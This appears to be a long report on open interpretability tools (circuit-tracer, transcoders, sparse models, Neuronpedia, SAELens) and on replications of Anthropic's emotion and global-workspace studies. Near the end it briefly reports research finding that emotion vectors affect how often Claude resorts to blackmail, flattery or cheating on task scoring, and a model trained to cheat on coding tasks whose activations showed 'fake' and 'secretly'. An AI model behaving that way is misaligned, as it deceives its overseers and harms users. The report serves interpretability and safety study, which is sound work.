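The largest omission is why a model attends to one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues' graphs follow the information that attention moves between tokens, but treat the attention pattern as given. In one example, the 18-layer model correctly completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph showed clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the answer, but almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mattered mainly by directing attention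 to the right words, which the graph cannot show.

Error terms are a more practical problem. Researchers can see that an error term influenced the answer but not what it represents or what caused it, so they can't trace a path back past it. If much of the influence on an answer comes from error terms, the graph may miss the mechanism completely.

A graph also explains the model's computation on only one prompt. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. The transcoder may hide the general method. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, but graphs for the same task show separate latents for particular combinations of numbers, as in a lookup table. A transcoder is trained to reproduce the MLP's output, which it can do without preserving the geometry.

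### The release of May 2025

Ameisen and colleagues had published code for viewing attribution graphs and advice on training cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), but no program for computing the graphs on open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a library for this on 29 May 2025. Two Anthropic Fellows, Hanna and Piotrowski, wrote the library, and Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, built a hosted version.

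The release supported two small models from other companies, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The Fellows trained the Llama transcoders, but the Gemma graphs used transcoders that Google DeepMind had released with Gemma Scope ten months earlier. Anthropic's code made those transcoders more useful, so a rise in papers about Gemma 2 2B after May 2025 could not be credited to one company's release alone.

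Circuit-tracer can run on modest hardware because it keeps most of the transcoders' weights on disk and loads them when needed. A model's transcoders are often much larger than the model itself. Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 for larger models. An RTX 3090 desktop card and a free GPU on Google Colab, an online notebook service, both have enough for Gemma 2 2B. Hanna and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open-source tools. Users also need only one prompt, whereas they previously had to build a dataset and choose a way to score the model's answers.

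Many people tried circuit-tracer as soon as it was released. Lin (2025) wrote in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* on 13 June that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. By early August the total was just over 7,000. Users made more than 300 graphs a day in the first two weeks and about 40 a day over the next eight weeks. Much of the early use was probably curiosity, and the count excludes graphs made by people who ran the library on their own machines.

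### The joint post of August 2025

In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a joint post by 18 people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research. Anthropic gave the other groups code. It also spent significant time helping them understand the method and implement it properly, according to Lin (2025) in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*.

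Several groups had reimplemented the method by then. EleutherAI wrote its own library, Attribute, independently of the Fellows. Goodfire built an internal version and used it to study how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Goodfire found that some latents favoured large numbers when the first year ended in a number close to 11, while others favoured them whatever the first year was. Another latent favoured even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help make the answer larger. The model seems to combine rough rules instead of comparing the two numbers.

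These reimplementations suggest that Anthropic's paper did more than its library to interest other well-equipped groups in the method. EleutherAI and Goodfire could write the software themselves, but the library may have mattered much more to a student with one GPU.

Four teams jointly compared eleven kinds of transcoder. On GPT-2, they trained each for 100 million tokens and tested it on 260 prompts. Their main measure was the replacement score, the share of influence on the answer that they could trace back to the prompt's tokens instead of to error terms. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) generally scored better than ordinary transcoders of about the same total size, but the difference was not dramatic. This matters to small groups because they can train ordinary transcoders a few layers at a time but have to train all of a CLT's layers together.

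The teams also tested skip connections, which Google DeepMind later found to simplify graphs on Gemma 3 1B. On GPT-2, transcoders with skip connections reproduced the MLPs more accurately, but their replacement scores were mostly no better. They had some advantage on Llama 3.2 1B, so the value of a skip connection seems to depend on the model or the measure. In another experiment, the teams trained transcoders to keep the whole model's predictions closer to the original, which improved the predictions but lowered the replacement score slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

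Outside groups may be able to train transcoders without shuffling the activation data, which could save them a lot of work. Storing the activations of a billion tokens from every layer of Llama 3.2 1B takes more than 130 terabytes, and Anthropic's team had put considerable effort into shuffling such data. Lindsey and colleagues report that skipping the shuffle made little difference to the finished transcoders, though training was less stable. This supports the guess behind Gemma Scope's partial shuffle.

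They wrote that in many cases error terms were "simply too prevalent" for them to trace the important circuits. The mechanisms they found in small open models were also often less interesting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Later versions

Version 0.2.0 came out with the joint post and added support for CLTs. Later additions mostly brought in more models and other groups' transcoders:

| Date or version | Main additions |
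|---|---|
| May 2025 | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with ordinary transcoders |
| August 2025 (0.2.0) | CLTs for the same two models, lower memory use |
| November 2025 (paper) | Transcoders for Qwen 3 models from 0.6B to 14B |
| April 2026 | Support for TopK transcoders trained at Meta |
| Version 0.5.0 | Gemma 3 from 270M to 27B, a CLT for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B |

The listing for *circuit-tracer* 0.5.0 on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, describes the code for Gemma 3 as experimental, slower and less memory-efficient. The listing includes transcoders from Gemma Scope 2, so this version dates from December 2025 or later. The package comes from the GitHub account Caerii, but its requested citation is a Decode Research repository, and the 2025 paper lists a third account. The project seems to have moved to Decode Research, and it is unclear whether the PyPI package is the official version.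 Results will be easier to repeat if researchers record which copy they used.

The most important extension came from outside the three companies. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University replaced both attention and the MLPs with sparse, more readable parts. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could draw these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. For an attention latent, the graph lists the pairs of latents that made the model attend from one token to another. This information was missing from the "National" example. Anthropic had also published a method for tracing attention in 2025, but OpenMOSS made its own method work on a model outsiders can use.

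### OpenAI's earlier releases

OpenAI's first three interpretability releases for language models are now useful to outsiders mostly as parts of other tools. In May 2023 it published GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons. Neuronpedia labelled latents mainly with a method based on that work until June 2025, when Lin introduced one that gave shorter labels and was better at recognising latents that predict a particular next token. Transformer Debugger, released in March 2024, combined such explanations with SAEs to help users investigate why a small model predicted one token rather than another. The SAE code released in June 2024 included fast routines for sparse calculations, which Google DeepMind later adapted. In tests for the joint post, OpenAI's routine ran a dictionary as fast as Meta's, in 0.84 seconds, but took twice as long on the backward pass needed for training (3.62 seconds against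 1.81). Neuronpedia still listed OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 Small in May 2026. Despite this outside use, it is unclear whether OpenAI still maintains the code for any of the three releases.

### Training a model with few connections

In the joint post, the researchers asked whether they could do without transcoders by training sparse models from the start. Three months later, Leo Gao and five colleagues at OpenAI published an attempt. They argued that circuits made from transcoder latents may partly reflect how the transcoder divides things up, not just how the model does.

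OpenAI researchers trained small models, similar in design to GPT-2, to predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with dense models and gradually reduced how many weights could stay nonzero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron in such a model has only a few input and output connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

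Gao and colleagues then looked for the part of a model that performs a given task. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, an automatic procedure searched for the smallest set of nodes that could perform it with a loss of 0.15. If this is the usual cross-entropy loss, the model typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%. A node is a very small part of the model, such as one neuron or one channel of an attention head, and an edge is a single nonzero weight. The procedure held every node outside the set at its average value, so that those nodes no longer responded to the prompt.

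### The string-closing circuit

In Python, a string that opens with a double quote must close with one, and the same goes for single quotes. After "print("hello", the model therefore has to remember which kind of quote came before "hello". Gao and colleagues found a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges that does this almost perfectly:

1. The model reads the opening bracket and the quote as one token. In the first MLP, one neuron responds positively to both kinds of quote, so it detects that a string has opened. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the kind.
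2. Several layers later, an attention head looks back from the last token. It uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and ignores "hello".
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from the opening quote to the last token.
4. A positive signal makes the model write a double quote, and a negative signal makes it write a single one.

The circuit explains why the attention head attends to the opening quote, a step that attribution graphs leave out. Gao and colleagues found that the circuit still worked when they held the rest of the model at its average values, and that removing the circuit badly damaged the model's performance.

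The test is limited because the task uses only 9 of the 41 edges that connect the circuit's four main components to the rest of the network. The rest serve other purposes. Only some of the nodes had the same clear meaning across all the training text.

A circuit for closing lists allowed a stronger test, because researchers could use it to predict the model's behavior on prompts they had not yet tried. The model chooses between one closing bracket and two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If this is right, a very long list should dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is some evidence that sparse and dense models can solve a problem in similar ways, though it comes from one simple task.

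The researchers worked through three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple, but could only partly explain the third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string.

### Circuit size, capability and cost

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted Python code equally well. The sparse model's circuits were on average about 16 times smaller for the same performance on the tasks.

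When OpenAI's researchers set more of a model's weights to zero without changing its total size, its circuits became smaller but its predictions became less accurate. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights did better on both measures, because it had more ways to arrange its connections. This suggests that very large sparse models could be capable and still have simple circuits. So far, though, the team has struggled to keep models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while Gemma 2 9B has billions.

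The amount of computing that sparse models require is a serious obstacle. According to Gao and colleagues, they need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of comparable ability, both in training and in use, because GPUs are built for dense calculations and save little work when most of the numbers are zero. A sparse equivalent of GPT-3, the level Gao hopes to reach, would therefore take roughly 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, or about 70 to 700 times as many as Gemma 2 9B. The actual number could be lower, because training methods have improved since 2020 and the team sees room to make sparse training more efficient, but training such a model would still be far beyond a university's means.

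Another approach, which would take less compute, is to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. The team trained sparse models alongside a four-layer dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. In one experiment, they used a prompt with a double-quoted string and changed the sparse model's signal for quote type to the value for a single quote. When they applied this change to the dense model through a bridge, it became much more likely to write a single quote. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect, and they describe both results as preliminary. They suggest that a bridged model could be used to explain a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, instead of everything a frontier model does.

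### What outsiders can do with the sparse models

OpenAI released the weights and pruned circuits of every sparse model used in the paper's experiments, along with code for viewing the circuits. Outsiders can therefore skip training, the step that takes the most compute, and the models are small enough to run on modest hardware. But the models were trained only on Python code, so they are of little use for studying refusals, deception or most other behaviour that worries safety researchers. A group that wants a sparse model of English has to train one. With circuit-tracer, a researcher can study how a supported model handles any short prompt, but the explanation is less complete and includes error terms.

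Neuronpedia worked with OpenAI on a viewer for one of the models. Lin and colleagues announced the viewer in April 2026, warning that it covered only the MLPs, that the work was not fully validated, and that researchers should be careful with it. Existing methods for labelling neurons gave useless labels such as "snippets of code", so they wrote a new method for Python that could produce labels such as "for loop and its iterable".

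By then, at least one outside project had started, in which Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim were trying to explain individual weights of the same model. They set a weight to zero, looked for the passages where this changed the model's predictions most, and asked whether they could write a short program that predicts when the weight matters. This standard is demanding and would make little sense in a dense model, where each neuron has thousands of connections.

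## Neuronpedia and the libraries that make releases usable

Google DeepMind publishes its SAEs as files of numbers. To study one, researchers need software that loads it, shows the text that activates each latent, searches thousands of latents at once, and lets them change a latent and see how the model responds. Decode Research, the small non-profit behind Neuronpedia and SAELens, makes much of this software.

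### Loading a dictionary

Google DeepMind's page for the Gemma 3 4B chat model explains how to load its SAEs with SAELens. The user installs the library and supplies two names. "gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post" identifies a set of SAEs, and "layer_12_width_16k_l0_small" specifies the one for layer 12 with about 16,000 latents, of which 10 to 20 fire at a time. SAELens has a list that matches such names to files, so it can load a company's release once someone has added that release to the list. Researchers can then switch to another group's SAE without rewriting much of their experiment.

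The researcher Joseph Bloom started SAELens, and its instructions still link to a GitHub account in his name. David Chanin now develops it, according to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026). The library can train several kinds of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs and Anthropic's version of the JumpReLU design, so outsiders can apply these methods to models the companies have not covered.

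A different library usually runs the language model itself. The best known is TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda wrote after leaving Anthropic and Bryce Meyer later took over. It gives each point in a model a standard name, such as "blocks.8.hook_resid_pre" for the residual stream entering block 8. The loading instructions on Google DeepMind's page use that name as an example, and Neuronpedia uses the same naming scheme for its Gemma 2 dictionaries.

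By January 2026, Neuronpedia was running several newer models, including Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 70B, with nnsight, a library from the academic project NDIF. Clément Dumas's add-on, nnterp, makes it easier to find the same point in models with different designs. Circuit-tracer now supports nnsight too and works with any model in Hugging Face's Transformers library, provided the user writes a short mapping and has transcoders for that model.

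In April 2026, Lin and colleagues announced SynthSAEBench, an addition to SAELens that addresses the lack of an agreed measure of SAE quality. It contains about 16,000 artificial features. Because its designers know what the features are, they can check whether an SAE has found them, which nobody can do for Gemma. However, a method that works well on artificial features might do badly on a real model.

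### From a sentence to a latent

Neuronpedia lets people look up latents without installing any of these libraries. Neuronpedia's documentation includes an example search with a sentence about Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*:

1. The user chooses a set of SAEs, in this case Bloom's for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, and types the sentence.
2. Neuronpedia runs the sentence through GPT-2 and the SAEs, then lists the latents that fired most strongly on any token.
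3. The sentence also mentions Pip, London and wealth, so many of the results have little to do with the title. The user selects the tokens of "Great Expectations" and reloads the search, which now ranks latents by their total activation on those tokens.
4. The first result is a latent that fires on "Great". The user can limit the results to certain layers, such as 2 and 4, or click on a latent to open its dashboard.

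The top result therefore seems to represent a word in the title rather than the novel. A researcher looking for a latent about Dickens would have to read further down the list, try other sentences, or search the labels by meaning, which works only if the labels are accurate.

Each dashboard's web address includes the model, the SAE and the latent's number, so researchers can point readers to a specific latent. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, the page shows the passages on which the latent fires most strongly, the tokens it makes more or less likely, and related neurons. The page also has a box for testing the latent on new text.

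Neuronpedia's dashboard for one latent in layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B lists "release", "Release", "released" and "releasing" among the tokens the latent promotes most. The tokens it suppresses most are mainly unrelated fragments from several languages. The latent therefore probably helps the model write some form of "release".

This dashboard draws on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens in total. That is enough to give many examples of a common latent, but one that fires once in a million tokens would have only about three. A researcher studying rare behaviour may need to download the dictionary and run it on more text.

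Users can also steer the model by strengthening or weakening a latent while it generates text. Since August 2025 they have been able to do this from an attribution graph, and Lin demonstrated it on the Dallas prompt. When he suppressed the "capital" group of latents, Gemma answered "Texas". When he suppressed the "Texas" group, it still answered with a state capital, but it gave New York's, "Albany". This is a quick, no-code version of the test that Hanna and Piotrowski ran with their library.

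### Writing millions of labels

Nobody can read the passages for every latent, so a language model writes most of the labels. Neuronpedia shows which model and method produced each label. For example, GPT-4o mini labelled a latent in a Llama 3.1 8B dictionary "various elements and attributes of software package documentation". The dashboard listed no scores from automatic tests of this label's accuracy.

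The method used to label a latent can matter as much as the model that writes the label. One Gemma latent fires just before the number 8. With the older method, based on OpenAI's 2023 work, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled it "citation numbers". Lin's method, introduced in June 2025, also gives the labelling model the tokens that come next, and it produced the label "say 8". Another latent's label changed from a mixture of locations, political words and code to "cities". Lin warned that the new method might miss subtle patterns over longer passages because it often uses lists of tokens without their full context.

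Neuronpedia's reference page *np_max-act-logits* describes the new method as an attempt to replicate the one Anthropic used for its attribution graphs. Neuronpedia then published its own code, so Anthropic's paper led to a free tool even though Anthropic had not released one.

Labelling the latents is also a large cost, which the company doesn't cover by releasing weights. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At those rates, labelling the more than 64 million latents that Neuronpedia was adding for Gemma Scope 2 would cost about $55,000 or $360,000. The estimate is old, and newer models may be cheaper, but if one site labels all the latents, research groups don't each have to pay to do it.

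### From a game to a research platform

Johnny Lin created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. The site depended on a company's release from the start. Lin (2025) writes in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that he used data and code from OpenAI's Superalignment team, along with data from Neuroscope, an earlier catalogue by Nanda.

Neuronpedia was also a game, with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop, in which players wrote explanations of neurons. They submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. But Lin decided the game served only one narrow research question. In early 2024 he closed it on Bloom's advice and turned Neuronpedia into a service for researchers.

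In *Announcing Neuronpedia* (2024), Lin and Bloom offered to host other people's SAEs and dashboards. Lin worked full-time on engineering, design and the product, while Bloom helped with overall direction. They started with SAEs for GPT-2 Small, and Gemma Scope followed that summer. Later collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI added attribution graphs and a viewer for sparse models.

Each collaboration required new code, and Neuronpedia didn't have enough engineers to keep up. In early 2025 Lin paused most major changes for two months to prepare the code for release. He wanted researchers to be able to build the technical parts of their own projects while Neuronpedia handled the interface and scaling. Along with the code, Neuronpedia released more than four terabytes of data on 11 models. By 28 November 2026, its home page listed 43 models.

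### Who pays for it

Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) names Decode Research as the operator and Ashgro Inc as its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor receives and administers money for a project.

Neuronpedia's most detailed budget is in an early request on Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects. The request was for $250,000 to run Neuronpedia for a year, including $90,000 for taxes, and described this amount as close to the minimum. The expected monthly costs were $3,000 to $5,000 for servers and databases, $3,000 for contractors and other help, and $5,000 to $7,000 for living costs. The year's start is given as February 2023, but this is probably an error for February 2024, since the site didn't exist in February 2023. The $250,000 was $100,000 less than the lowest salary in Anthropic's March 2026 advertisement for an interpretability scientist.

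When Lin and Bloom announced the new Neuronpedia, they had a year of funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks from AI and other threats. Decode later asked for money for the computing needed to generate dashboards. Nanda, the head of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, wrote in a comment on Manifund's *Decode research compute for generating dashboards* that he had suggested the request and expected to fund at least part of it. This shows that he has a close connection to the site, but it isn't evidence that the company paid.

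In November 2026, Neuronpedia listed its supporters as Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, the grantmaker AISTOF, Anthropic, Manifund and others. Anthropic was the only one of the three companies on the list. Neither the home page nor Lin's posts give the amounts, so it is unclear how much Neuronpedia depends on Anthropic's money.

In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) thank the cloud company Modal for providing the computing power used to train SAEs for two Qwen 3.5 models. Researchers who need more than the standard API limit can email Neuronpedia, which can raise the limit for a set period, free of charge.

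### What the companies need from Neuronpedia

Google DeepMind and Anthropic send people to Neuronpedia for parts of their releases. Google DeepMind offered its Gemma Scope 2 demonstration "courtesy of Neuronpedia", and its model page suggests visiting the site to see what kinds of latents each size of SAE finds. The team's post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* said Neuronpedia would soon host a page for drawing attribution graphs with the new transcoders. When Anthropic released circuit-tracer, Neuronpedia hosted the interface.

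Neuronpedia is a small organisation, and its workload can delay part of a company's release. Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025. On 28 January, 40 days later, Neuronpedia was still adding dashboards and labels for some models and hoped to finish by 14 February. Researchers could already download the weights, so the delay mainly affected people who relied on the website.

A shared site is probably more useful to researchers than separate ones would be, even though Google and Anthropic could afford to build their own. Researchers can compare models from several companies without learning a new interface each time. The companies also don't have to maintain a demonstration after the team behind it has moved on, as with OpenAI's 2024 SAEs, which Neuronpedia still hosts.

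### How far Neuronpedia follows the companies

Neuronpedia's blog had 13 posts between March 2025 and November 2026. Judging by their titles, subtitles and the releases already described, eight featured new work from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including all five posts from January to July 2026. Two of the last three posts, one on Neuronpedia's own engine and one on a catalogue of neurons, did not feature such work.

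Company launches can also delay Neuronpedia's work for everyone else. The attribution-graph release did so, at least for a few weeks. In June 2025, Lin apologised to outside programmers whose contributions were waiting for review and explained that the release had kept Neuronpedia busy.

Neuronpedia exists to support other people's releases. Its *Introduction* describes its role as letting researchers do research and aiming to "accelerate them by doing everything else". It often extends the releases too. Within four days of the July 2026 release of Anthropic's Jacobian lens, a tool for reading concepts inside a model, Neuronpedia had added support for 10 more models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families.

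The home page from 28 November 2026 shows how much of the catalogue comes from the companies. This count includes work by Anthropic's Fellows with the companies' own:

| Releases on the home page | Three companies and Anthropic's Fellows | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Featured | 7 | 2 |
| Not featured | 3 | 25 |

The companies and Fellows account for seven of the nine featured releases but only 10 of all 37, so a visitor who sees only the top of the page would overestimate how much Neuronpedia depends on them. But a huge release like Gemma Scope 2 counts the same as a single SAE, so the companies' share of the latents is much larger than their share of the releases. Eight of the 27 other releases come from Neuronpedia itself, Chanin or Bloom, so not all are independent contributions from the wider field.

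The choice of models also leans towards Google, with 21 of the 43 from its Gemma family and 12 from Alibaba's Qwen. Yet the SAEs listed for Gemma 4 are Chanin's, so researchers did not have to wait for Google DeepMind to provide them. Users also have some influence over which models are added. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* reports adding Llama 3.3 70B "by popular demand", with an SAE from Goodfire. In June 2026, Lin and Chanin polled users on which models to add next.

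### Limits on use

By June 2025, researchers' programs were sending Neuronpedia up to 100,000 API requests a day, or a little more than one a second on average. To prevent a few users from taking most of the capacity, it restricts how much each can do:

| Date | Service | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Attribution graphs | 64 tokens per prompt |
| November 2025 | Batches of prompts on Llama 3.3 70B | Four prompts of up to 256 tokens per request |
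| May 2026 | Natural language autoencoders | 120 requests an hour, each for up to 16 tokens |

Under the last limit, a user can translate the activations for at most 1,920 tokens an hour, about the length of a short article, which is enough to explore an idea but slow for a large experiment. Lin and Chanin asked researchers not to "hammer the API" for individual latents when they could download the data in bulk. Adding a new SAE also takes staff time. Neuronpedia's *Upload Your SAEs* describes a partly manual process that begins with a form, which the team promises to answer within 72 hours.

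Neuronpedia responded to the shortage of computing power mainly by writing faster software, called interp-engine. Lin's announcement, *Introducing* (2026), reports that interp-engine processes text over 40 times as fast as Hugging Face's standard library on DeepSeek V4 Flash. In a demonstration of the Jacobian lens on the same model, it finished about seven times faster. These are Neuronpedia's own measurements. Lin says the gains allow higher usage limits, larger models and longer prompts.

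Lin's team also compared interp-engine's results for more than 50 models with those of other libraries, and found several cases in which another library was wrong. Lin doesn't say which libraries or whether the errors had affected published research. Sharing a library saves a lot of work, but one mistake in it can affect many studies, so it helps to have several libraries to check against one another.

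### Copies and community tools

Researchers who run a private copy of Neuronpedia avoid the site's usage limits and could keep using the tools if Decode ran out of money. They would have to pay for their own servers, though, and someone would still have to keep the code working with new models. In early 2025 Lin was Neuronpedia's main contributor, so losing him could have been as serious as losing a funder. Chanin and Hanna have since taken on some of the work by contributing to the libraries. By July 2026, volunteers were also making many more contributions to SAELens.

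Other people have built tools that use Neuronpedia's data. Melissa Wessel's NP-Feature-Compare shows two latents side by side, for example to compare a base model with its chat version. Michael J. Kenney wrote a program that uses a technique from biology to find recurring patterns in attribution graphs. Davide Zani's InterpKit runs common experiments on a user's own machine with one-line commands, so it relies less on Neuronpedia's servers.

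Zach Goldfine built a tool for repeating the experiments in interpretability papers on different models. He used it for a draft replication of Anthropic's study of emotion concepts in Claude, running versions of the experiments on six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The replication can test whether similar patterns appear in other models, but it cannot check Anthropic's results for Claude.

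Some contributors have trained the components themselves. Caleb DeLeeuw made early versions of a natural language autoencoder for Gemma 4 E2B on a consumer GPU with 4 gigabytes of memory. Andy Xu trained another for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Neuronpedia found Xu's surprisingly usable for simple concepts, but could not use it to reproduce more complex results, such as signs that a model plans ahead when writing poetry.

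## What the companies keep closed and what they gain by releasing

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI release tools mainly for models that anyone can download. They withhold the models they sell and nearly everything they have trained on those models.

### What each company withholds

| | Models | Dictionaries | Data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every version of Claude | Those trained on Claude | Claude's training data, the code for some studies |
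| Google DeepMind | Gemini | Any trained on Gemini | Training text for Gemini and Gemma, the activations stored for Gemma Scope |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 and later flagship models | The SAE that found 16 million patterns in GPT-4 | Training data for its GPT models |

Google DeepMind publishes Gemma's weights but not its training text, so researchers can't look up which documents Gemma learned a concept from. When Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope in 2024, they did not announce any code for training SAEs. OpenAI has also released some open-weight models, such as GPT-OSS 20B. It published its SAEs for GPT-2 Small, but for GPT-4 it only let people browse some of the latents.

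A dictionary trained on Claude would reveal the model's width even to people without the weights, because each direction in the dictionary contains that many numbers.

### Emotion concepts, April 2026

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotions. They had the model write 205,200 stories, 12 on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations on its stories from the 50th token onwards and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed patterns that also varied a lot in neutral text. They call the resulting direction for each emotion an emotion vector.

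The vectors seem to respond to the meaning of a message. When the researchers raised the dose in a sentence about taking Tylenol from safe to dangerous, the activations changed, although the other words stayed the same.

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the team asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo rating, as used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Sofroniew and colleagues also report that the vectors influence how often Claude resorts to blackmail, flatters users or cheats on the scoring of a task. They call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that the patterns do not imply that Claude feels anything.

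Anthropic published the list of emotions, the topics and the prompts, but not the code or the stories. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) at ETH Zurich rebuilt the method from its description and applied it to Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using only nine stories per emotion. In Claude, the main dimension along which the emotion vectors vary has a 0.81 correlation with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The ETH team found peak correlations of 0.76 for Apertus and 0.83 for Gemma. The correlation with arousal, meaning how excited or calm an emotion is, reached at most 0.45, compared with 0.66 in Claude, and at most 0.21 when Apertus had written the stories.

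*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) followed Anthropic's method more closely. Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a new set of 205,200 stories, then recorded how the base version of Gemma 2 27B processed them. The correlation was 0.72 for pleasantness and 0.67 for arousal. The arousal correlation was almost the same as in Claude, but it held only in the later layers and with all 171 emotions included, so Hollowell did not count the arousal result as replicated.

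Anthropic had not released its stories or code, so Hollowell could not tell whether the remaining differences came from the model or from the reconstruction. Both outside teams published their own code, so the next group will not have to start from a description.

Neither team tested whether the vectors change what a model does. Their results support the claim that language models arrange emotions roughly as people do. This may be less remarkable than it sounds, because Hollowell found much of the arrangement already present in the fixed vectors Gemma uses to represent individual tokens, before any layer has processed them. The claim that an emotion vector can make a model more likely to blackmail someone matters more for safety, and it still rests on Anthropic's experiments.

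### A global workspace, July 2026

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) claims that Claude keeps a small set of concepts available to reason with and put into words, while most of its processing runs without them. The paper compares this set to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists use to explain why people can describe certain thoughts but not how they keep their balance.

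Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer l, they compute a matrix:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(l)

Here h(l) is the activation in the residual stream at layer l, and h(final) is the activation at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The matrix records how much a tiny change at layer l affects the end of the computation, averaged over token positions and 1,000 prompts. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by the matrix and treat the result as if it were the model's final activation:

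word scores = softmax(W × norm(J(l) h(l)))

The norm function rescales the numbers, W is the model's own table for turning activations into scores for tokens, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are words the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging matters because an activation might promote a word in one passage for reasons specific to that passage.

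When Claude is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" partway through the computation, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. In another test, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude processed a Spanish passage. Claude then named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

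These swaps don't always work. According to *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, swapping one country for another gave the right answer for the new country in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

This time Anthropic released its code, under a licence that allows commercial use, and many of the prompts from its experiments. Neuronpedia was able to fit lenses for dozens of open models because the method takes little compute and doesn't require petabytes of storage. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Nanda estimates that ten prompts of 128 tokens are enough for a lens that works well. For a model as wide as Gemma 2 27B, that means about 46,000 short backward passes.

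Nanda also reported that he had replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. Anthropic had invited his commentary and published it alongside the study, so an outside check was available from the first day. Outside checks on the emotion study came later, from the ETH paper after about two months and Hollowell's after five.

| | Emotion concepts | Global workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Code from Anthropic | No | Yes |
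| Text from Anthropic | Prompts and word lists, but not the stories | Experiment prompts, but not the text used to fit Claude's lenses |
| Open models checked | Apertus-8B, Gemma-4-E4B, Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3.6 27B, with a small test on Gemma 3 4B |
| What outsiders reproduced | How the emotions are arranged | The core claims, including some swaps |

### What outsiders could not repeat

The workspace experiments most clearly relevant to safety used models and data that only Anthropic has. In one, Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a model that Anthropic had trained to cheat on coding tasks. As the model began replying to ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly", which almost never appeared for a normal model. In another, the team compared Claude with its base version, from before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant. When a user mentioned taking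 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, the lens showed "dangerous" while the finished model was still processing the message, but did not show it for the base version.

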